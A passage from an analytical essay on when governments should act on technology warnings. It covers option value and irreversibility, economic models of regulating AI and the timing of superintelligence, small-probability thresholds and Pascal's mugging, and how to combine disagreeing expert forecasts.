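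Forgetting has the opposite effect. Governments ignored 30 of the 60 groundless warnings, and few people will remember a prediction that nobody acted on and that didn't come true. If 25 of those disappear from the record, the apparent share of sound warnings rises from 22 to 29 per cent. A historian who starts from disasters and looks for people who foresaw them will find almost only sound warnings. These errors bias the share in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

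The record is more useful for judging the separate claims within a warning than the warning as a whole. Franck and colleagues predicted the Soviet bomb well because they knew what physicists in other countries understood, but they had no comparable knowledge of how Stalin would respond to an offer. Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry, although official estimates of its effect rose and fell for a decade. A pattern drawn from only a few epidemics misled the swine flu experts. In these cases, a good argument about a mechanism was worth more than a precise figure for the damage, but the cases are too few and too famous to establish a rule.

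Past cases show that people can hold back a valuable technology, sometimes for decades, so a warning is not pointless merely because somebody would profit from ignoring it. They also show that agreement among respectable scientists and governments doesn't guarantee that everyone complies. The Soviet breach was large and stayed hidden for more than a decade.

Mirror bacteria offer a chance to keep a better record of how a warning turns out. If nobody has made any by the 2050s, people will argue about whether restraint worked or the task was too hard. Biologists are also trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, which they have not yet managed. If they have succeeded by then, restraint will be the more likely explanation. If not, the difficulty of the task will be enough to explain the absence of mirror bacteria.

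## Should a government act before the evidence is in?

Biologists who stopped trying to make mirror bacteria can resume if the danger turns out to be small, but if someone made the bacteria and they spread, nobody could reverse the spread. Economists have studied such choices for half a century. They can show the value of delaying an irreversible step, and when delay is a mistake.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared developing wild land with preserving it, and the French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Suppose a developer can build now or wait a few years, by which time people will know more about what the land is worth in its natural state. A developer who waits can use that knowledge to decide whether to build. Many analysts would miss this advantage because they would work out the average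 future value of each use and pick the higher one. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having overlooked it, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

These analysts left out option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. If *D* is the future value of developed land, *P* is its future value if preserved, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

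option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

On average, choosing after new information arrives can't be worse than choosing before, so option value is never negative. It is zero if no possible information would change the choice. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, option value matters only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher shows that option value is the same quantity investors calculate when a firm can postpone building a factory, and that it works like an option to buy a share later at a fixed price.

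### A worked example

Suppose a technology is worth +3 to society with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and nobody can withdraw it once the government permits it. Permitting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. A permanent ban is worth zero, so permitting the technology has the higher expected value.

Now suppose the government can find out which case holds by waiting, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.5. It then permits the technology only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9. The option value is the expected loss that waiting avoids, 0.2 × 10 = 2. Subtracting the 0.5 makes waiting worth 1.5 more than permitting the technology immediately.

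Option value is also an argument against a permanent ban. If the chance of the bad case were 0.3, permitting the technology now would be worth −0.9, so a ban would be better by the ordinary sum. But waiting would be worth 1.6, because the technology would probably turn out to be good and the government could then allow it.

Waiting may not settle the question. If it reveals the truth only with probability *q*, and the government otherwise permits the technology knowing no more than before, then waiting is worth 2.4*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) − 0.5. This exceeds 0.4 when *q* is above 0.25, so even a study with a one-in-three chance of giving an answer would be worth the delay.

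A rival may also build the technology while the government waits. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, leaving everyone with the gamble worth 0.4, and that otherwise waiting reveals the truth. Waiting is then worth 2.4(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r* − 0.5, which exceeds 0.4 when *r* is below 0.75. So a government can be right to wait even if it thinks a rival will probably build the technology first.

If both problems apply and are independent, waiting is the better choice when *q*(1 − *r*) is above 0.25, so with an even chance of learning the truth, the chance of being overtaken has to be below 0.5. The choice also depends on how good or bad a rival's win would be for this country. If its value is −1 instead of 0.4, even a study certain to reveal the truth is worth waiting for only when *r* is below 0.44. The two advisers on superintelligence, one who wants to stop it and one who wants to build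 it first, could agree on every probability and still disagree about that value.

The government has to compare what it would lose by waiting with the expected loss that waiting could avoid, multiplied by the chance that waiting works. If the bad case were worth −2 instead of −10, permission would be worth 2.0 and waiting 1.9. The government should then permit the technology at once, even though it would be just as irreversible. Unlike some versions of the precautionary principle, this reasoning sets no special standard for irreversible harm. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which one then weighs against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote this in *Quasi-Option Value* against critics who thought the theory always favoured preservation.

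### When only trying it will tell

In the worked example, evidence arrives while the government waits. But sometimes the only way to get information is to go ahead, which is a reason to go ahead with at least some of the project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where nobody can learn how much there is without drilling. They thought such cases were less common in environmental disputes, because the uncertainty is usually about the harm, which scientists can often study separately.

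New technologies often combine the two. A laboratory can test whether an AI model will help someone make a weapon, but only use will show how a profession changes after ten years of relying on it. Fisher and Hanemann add that much depends on how much development it takes to learn the answer. In the worked example, suppose a trial costs 0.5, reveals whether the technology is bad, and, if it is, does a fraction *s* of the full harm. The trial is worth 1.9 − 2*s*, so a trial that does a twentieth of the harm is worth 1.8, nearly as much as waiting for free evidence. A trial is better than full permission if *s* is below 0.75. A gene drive that doesn't fade could have an *s* close to 1.

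*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a rule for regulators. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator either releases the algorithm to the public or withdraws it. In the paper's model, a tax on the expected harm works less well because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

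A government could also let developers go ahead and make them pay for any damage. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, depending on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. Liability is less suited to harm that is both irreversible and very large. No company can pay for damage many times its own value, and a developer that knows this will ignore the part of the loss it could never cover.

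### Choosing how much to do

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that it can fail when people choose how much to do and each extra unit matters less than the last. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains his example of a person who divides their wealth over three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so saving keeps options open. Before the second period, the person learns what return later savings will earn.

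If the person strongly prefers steady spending, the prospect of this information makes them save less. The information will help them divide the remaining money sensibly, which makes the later periods better, so they can spend more now to even things out. A government deciding how fast a technology may spread could reason in the same way, and accept slightly more risk today because it expects to manage the later stages better.

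Narain and colleagues considered this a special case, because analysts normally add up benefits over time, however unevenly they are spread. They also rejected another of Epstein's apparent exceptions to the theory, in which a firm has to choose how much machinery to buy before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price sometimes makes the firm buy more machinery. But if workers are a poor substitute for machines, a firm with few machines can't expand when the price is high, so buying more keeps its options open.

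A government may have to pay for inspectors now to be able to halt a technology later. Doing nothing costs less but may leave it with fewer choices.

### Irreversible costs on both sides

Restrictions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke. If the pollution later turns out to be harmless, that money has been wasted, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. But some pollution stays in the environment for decades, and this favors acting now, because acting later could not secure the same benefit. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis leaves out both considerations.

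Pindyck modelled a government that can commit permanently to ending emissions of a pollutant. The harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. The government should act only when that harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that ordinary analysis would require, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how unpredictable the harm is. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no trend in the harm and typical random changes of 10 per cent a year, the multiplier is about 1.4. With changes of 20 per cent a year, it is 2, so greater uncertainty means a longer wait before regulating.

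Pindyck's model applies the same principle as Arrow and Fisher's, although it seems to contradict them. They treated development as the irreversible step, whereas he treated regulation as irreversible. In his simplest version, harm also rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, so there is no threshold beyond which action stops working. His model therefore suits an expensive, permanent rule against a gradual harm much better than a temporary restriction on something that may soon pass a point of no return.

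A temporary restriction can become permanent. In the worked example, suppose there is a probability *k* that the government fails to lift the restriction even when the evidence is good. Waiting is then worth 2.4(1 − *k*) − 0.5, which is better than permission only when *k* is below 0.625. Many countries kept lifetime bans on blood donation long after testing had made them unnecessary, so *k* is not zero. An expiry date would lower *k*, but the restriction might then lapse before the evidence arrived.

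Waiting can cause harm that is just as permanent, such as deaths from malaria while a government studies gene drives. The 0.5 in the example represents all such losses. If it were above 2, permitting the technology now would be better than waiting even for perfect information.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Several recent models apply these ideas to AI. Their recommendations differ, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what a delay achieves and who benefits from it.

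*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the industries that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people initially see a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology has a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year. If no disaster occurs, their estimate falls to 8 per cent after ten years and 3 per cent after twenty.

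The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Companies would adopt it too fast on their own, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with taxes that differ between industries. If it can't do that, it can at least keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

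Their most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Suppose the new technology already produces twice as much as the old one, so an industry that adopts it gains 1 a year, measured in units of the old technology's output. The chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year, half of the industries could not switch back, and the damage would be one and a half times the new technology's output. The discount rate is 5 per cent and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 3 per cent a year, the expected loss from adopting it is 0.83 a year, which is less than the gain, so adoption is worthwhile. If it improves by 4 per cent, the expected loss is 1.33, which is more than the gain, so the industry should wait.

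This happens because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because most of a fast-improving technology's benefits lie far in the future, where a short delay hardly affects them. The result depends on assuming that damage is large and proportional to capability, which is plausible for AI-assisted cyberattacks but less so for a harm that does not get worse as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology, which leaves out any learning benefit from wider use.

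*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn both by expanding its technology, which it can't reverse, and by letting time pass. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator limits expansion to the path it would choose if it ran the company itself, and revises the limit as new information arrives. The company may expand as fast as it likes within the limit and pays no tax.

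If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, society would want it to, because the company is more willing to take risks and anything that persuades it to hold back would also persuade society. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on what the regulator would have achieved alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. Among the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found a similar guarantee for a policy that resembles a regulatory sandbox.

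The proof shows what form a policy should take, but not how strict it should be. It also concerns a single company, whose scale the regulator can measure and whose expansion it can stop. A limit on one company gives a weaker guarantee if an unregulated rival can overtake that company.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and building them had taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is a fair example of learning by doing. The lack of significant harm is weak evidence about whether the letter was right when it appeared, because a wrong decision can still turn out well. In the worked example, permitting the technology turns out well four times in five, although waiting was clearly the better choice.

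### Whose lives count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different conclusion by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. Nearly all of them will die within a century, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

In an invented example, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that went well would give them 1,000. Even with a 90 per cent chance that it killed everyone immediately, the average time they could expect to have left would rise from 40 years to 100.

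A delay can still be worthwhile if the risk falls quickly enough. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of those alive. If the current risk is 20 per cent and the benefits are very large, a year's delay helps existing people on average only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety researchers might easily achieve that in a good year but might fall short in a bad one. For many of the values he tried, Bostrom found that the best approach was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

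Counting future generations would change the answer a great deal. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, so someone who counts them could accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left this perspective out and that it would have to be included before deciding what is best overall. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

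A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* considered the paper's calculation almost irrelevant to policy, but expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that knowing what that part implies is useful. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

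Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but a government can't use the result without adding what he left out. It also has to consider that the gamble is better for some people than for others. A healthy twenty-year-old has more to lose from an early catastrophe than someone who is dying. If a government averages over both, it misses that the twenty-year-old would refuse the gamble and the dying person would accept it.

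### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A delay can give people time to make a technology safer, as well as time to find out how dangerous it is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a government can promise to limit both the danger of AI and the delay. Both promises come from proposals by the AI Futures Project, which suggested capping each company's monthly risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1 per cent. The project also estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

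Gan's model covers the period from the Automated Coder, the point at which AI can replace a company's programmers, to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Safety research reduces the danger from every later model, by an amount that Gan calls its productivity. Nobody knows how large this amount is, so the government has to write its rules without knowing it.

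The danger is an irreversible loss of human control, which is modelled as a monthly hazard rate. The rate can exceed 1 because the danger may be concentrated in a few days. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, which means a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month at that rate. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The table shows how Gan derives the lowest productivity at which anyone could stay within both limits.

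| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard of operating the final model without any safety research | 2.82 a month |
| Reduction needed to reach the ceiling | About 57-fold, or 5.8 halvings |
| Time per halving if all computing power goes to safety research | 2.9 months |
| Shortest possible time to make the final model safe enough | 17.2 months |
| Time available (18 months plus 12 of delay) | 30 months |
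| Minimum productivity, compared with the model's standard value | 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 |

If safety research might be only half as productive as the standard value, no rule can guarantee that the government will keep both promises. It would have to accept more danger or more delay. Even productivity of 0.57 times the standard value may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

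Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, while its total computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. With this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the standard value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether a workable plan exists.

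At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed and standard productivity. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the service's value over five years. If the government could rule out productivity below the standard value, it could use a version of the plan in which customers lose about 4 per cent. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be valuable even if it did nothing to settle how dangerous AI is.

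The monthly ceiling does not by itself keep the total risk low. A laboratory that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's total risk is much lower because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares about the total risk should therefore limit it directly.

Slowing down can also increase the danger. Gan separates the risk of taking each step towards a stronger model from the risk of having a dangerous model in operation. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but keeps each model in operation for longer. In Gan's risk model, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety work raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

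The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. In Gan's standard case, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, when the existing models are still fairly safe, whereas Bostrom advises hurrying first and pausing later. But Gan's best starting date moves to the tenth month if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Gan and Bostrom could therefore agree if they knew how much researchers can learn about a powerful system by studying a weaker one.

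### Which of Gan's numbers are judgments

None of the main risk figures was measured. Gan takes the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the 12-month limit from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also takes from it the estimate that regulation based on independent risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan assumes that such regulation would be equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The result, that research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger each month, is the model's standard value for productivity. A government that checks whether productivity is at least 0.69 of that value is therefore comparing an unknown number with one derived from an opinion.

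Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including each activity's share of computing power and a tenfold increase in research speed by the end. The model also includes no danger after the final milestone, on the theory that an AI still under control by then could help with its successors.

Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent, although the questions differed. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent and the rest of the model, including the ceiling, stayed the same, the required reduction would shrink from 57-fold to about fourfold, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. In Gan's own test with lower risks, the minimum stays the same only because the test lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

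In the model, the laboratory also obeys the rules, the rival appears only as a fixed time limit, and assessors can measure a monthly hazard accurately enough to enforce a ceiling on it. Nobody has yet measured the hazard from AI that accurately. The algebra does not depend on the risk figures, so a government with better figures could use them instead. At present the model is more useful for showing which promises conflict than for choosing a level of risk.

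### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma of control needs much less information. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that people lose less if they abandon them. He also recommended keeping several alternatives in use and building many small units instead of a few large ones.

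Collingridge looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct, such as long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure. He found them in high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also described how forecasts can make inflexible choices look safer than they are. Electricity planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers got used to plentiful electricity, and the growth in demand then seemed to prove the planners right.

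Flexibility usually costs money, because large units are often cheaper to run. In the worked example, suppose engineers can make a version that is worth only 2.6 in the good case, but that the government can withdraw after a loss of 0.5 in the bad case. Permitting this version now is worth 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.98, slightly more than waiting for perfect information about the original. Whether a technology is correctable depends partly on how quickly people notice the harm. If noticing it took longer and the loss reached 1, the value would be 1.88, and waiting would be slightly better.

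People also learn less under a ban than under Collingridge's approach, because they learn only what researchers can find out without using the technology. The ban itself may be hard to lift. Collingridge's approach would let people use many technologies while changing how engineers design them and how fast they spread. For example, a government might allow gene drives that fade out but not ones that persist, or let hospitals use AI only if doctors regularly work without it.

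Some technologies may have no correctable version. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps, which for a persistent gene drive comes close to a ban. For superintelligence, a small first step would offer no protection if nobody could switch the system off after discovering a mistake.

Competition is another obstacle, as Collingridge recognised. A company that pays extra to keep its product easy to withdraw may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the flexible version may survive only if a rule requires the same of every company. Small steps can also add up, so a ministry that hands one task after another to AI should keep checking how much it would cost to reverse them all together.

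## How much should a small or disputed probability count?

Before it restricts a technology, a government needs to know how likely the harm must be to justify the cost. The usual rule is to act when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss the action would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. The government should act if *p* is above *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*). If a restriction costs $1 billion and would avert a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is 1 billion ÷ (0.1 × 1 trillion), or 1 per cent. The government should therefore act on a harm with a probability of 3 per cent, but not on one with a probability of half a per cent.

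The rule compares averages, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) explains that these guide some decisions better than others. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected deaths on a region's roads from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. That doesn't happen in a single choice between a 0.1 per cent chance of killing fifty people and a 10 per cent chance of killing one. The first option has the lower average number of deaths, but Hansson sees no compelling reason to prefer it if the choice comes only once. A government that faces many warnings can apply the rule to all of them and expect to gain overall, but good decisions elsewhere could not make up for a nuclear war. A government that dislikes such gambles might therefore act even when *p* is somewhat below the threshold.

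### The share that action would avert

People argue mostly about *p*, but *e* affects the answer just as much and is often harder to estimate. The table shows how the threshold in the example depends on *e*.

| Share of the harm averted (*e*) | Probability above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | Never pays |

An estimate of *e* usually combines several guesses. Suppose a ministry has a two in three chance of acting in time and a 30 per cent chance of getting rival countries to cooperate, and would avert half the harm if it did both. Multiplying these gives an *e* of 0.1. If the chance of cooperation is really 5 per cent, *e* is about 0.017 and the threshold rises to 6 per cent.

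Past cases provide little evidence about *e*, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can say, for example, how much of the nuclear arms race Bohr's and Franck's proposals would have averted. The value of *e* can even be negative, for instance if a country that stops gives the lead to a more reckless rival. In that case, no probability of harm would justify the action.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) shows that the justified spending depends heavily on the probability. By his estimate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified. This assumes that the spending removes the whole risk; if it removed only a tenth, the justified amount would be about 0.5 per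 cent of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model, which allows for uncertainty about effectiveness, supports spending at least 1 per cent of GDP in most of the cases he considered, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If *L* is large enough, the rule can justify a measure even when the probability of harm is tiny. If each life is worth $1 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A $1 billion measure that averts a tenth of the harm would then be worth its cost at a probability of about one in 800,000. If we also count 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, it would be worth its cost at one in a trillion. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the interests of these vast future populations, because the same argument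 would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They think ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

If a decision always depends on probability multiplied by stakes, whoever claims the largest stakes can determine it. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by hands over five dollars. Bostrom turned this into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger can do this, so he would gain 1,000 happy days on average, and he hands over the wallet. If Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could get the same result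 by promising more days.

Pascal could reply that keeping the wallet is just as likely to bring a vast reward, which is how Hansson's test of alternative effects would deal with a bare possibility. Yudkowsky worried that the two chances might not cancel exactly. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference would decide the matter. Pascal could also say that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. That is reasonable for a story someone can make up on the spot, but it doesn't hold for every risk. The damage from an engineered plague, for example, depends on biology, and the plague doesn't become a thousand times less likely whenever the population at risk is a thousand times larger. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes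 in calculating expected values, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

A simpler defence is to ignore any probability below some limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes a principled way to set one but acknowledges that it is still a little arbitrary. Regulators already do something similar. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed limits for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million.

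People can get round a minimum probability by dividing a risk into smaller parts. A danger with a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year has about a one in 365,000 chance of happening today, so a government that assessed risks daily and ignored anything below one in 100,000 would never have to act on it. Similarly, a thousand laboratories could each run a risk just under the limit and together create a serious one. Hansson also cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that people who believe stealing even a penny violates someone's rights don't accept a minimum size for a harm, so they have no obvious basis for a minimum probability.

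Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a deeper difficulty. Suppose someone with a certain benefit may repeatedly exchange it for one ten times as large that is 10 per cent less likely to arrive. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after 200 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion of getting anything. They call someone who accepts every exchange "reckless", and such a person is open to mugging. A "timid" person must at some point refuse an exchange that lowers the probability only slightly, however much larger the new benefit is. Both positions have implausible consequences, and nobody has found a rule that avoids them all.

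Most warnings about technology don't require a solution to this paradox. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the charge that concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging by saying that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. A government can also check whether a warning works like the mugger's offer, in which the mugger can make the stakes a million times larger without offering any more evidence. If someone answers every doubt about *p* by making *L* bigger, the government has good reason to stop multiplying the two and ask for evidence.

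### Errors in the argument itself

Some very small probabilities come from careful scientific calculations, and these can be too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

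P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, we still think disaster is unlikely and put the chance at one in 1,000. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, and the total is just over that. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

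The chance of error is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

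Ord and colleagues applied this to particle colliders. A safety study for an American collider put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The study needed about thirty steps to reach that figure. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a real gap in the safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and still found the risk to be tiny.

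A similar problem arises when critics ask a court to stop an experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to support such a number, so a judge would learn more by asking how likely the argument is to be wrong.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any other answer is higher. With most estimates, a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Allowing for mistakes also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an adviser argues that a technology has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If there is an even chance that the argument is sound, and the risk is otherwise 2 per cent, the combined figure is 46 per cent. Arguments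 about how whole societies will react to a technology nobody has built are far less reliable than particle physics, so the allowance for error should be much larger.

The hardest term to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. For most everyday actions it is negligible, because nobody can suggest how something like dropping a pencil could end the world. Researchers can also reduce the chance of error, as the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider did by using three arguments in sequence. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which makes the evidence from natural collisions more reassuring. If they can shed it, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail. Ord and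 colleagues also recommend appointing one team to argue that the danger is real and another to try to assess it objectively.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent and another at 0.5 per cent. The average is about 25 per cent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1 and about 0.005, and the square root of their product is 0.071, which corresponds to a probability of about 7 per cent. If a measure is worthwhile only when the probability is above 10 per cent, a government would adopt it using the first method and reject it using the second.

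Supporters of the geometric mean, also called logarithmic pooling, argue that it takes low probabilities seriously, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) puts it. If the sceptical expert lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.0005 per cent, the average would stay at about 25 per cent, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.2 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this sensitivity as a fault, because one unreliable expert can push the result as low as they like. Someone making a decision should care more about the possibility that the worried expert has good reasons. A reader replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average is one in a hundred, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

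The right way to pool the experts' probabilities depends on how they came to disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out what each rule assumes. The table applies the paper's rules to the two experts, using the geometric mean as a compromise when both have read the same evidence differently.

| How the experts came to disagree | Method | Combined estimate |
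|---|---|---|
| One of them has the right model, but nobody knows which | Average | 25% |
| They interpret the same evidence differently | Geometric mean of the odds | 7% |
| They have independent evidence, and both started from 50% | Multiply the odds | 0.5% |
| They have independent evidence, and both started from 0.5% | Multiply the odds, then remove the duplicated starting point | 50% |

In the third case, the worried expert started at 50 per cent and is still there, so only the sceptic's evidence counts. In the fourth, the sceptic has learned nothing, and the answer depends on the worried expert's evidence. The same two estimates can therefore support almost any conclusion between them, so a government has to ask the experts what they believed beforehand and what changed their minds.

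Tests on questions with known answers can't settle which method suits a unique catastrophe. A participant in the online discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that medians and averages of log odds did far better than plain averages on such questions. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But most of those questions concerned ordinary events a few years ahead. A cautious official can calculate the result under each method and check whether the decision changes. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the official would act in three of the four rows.

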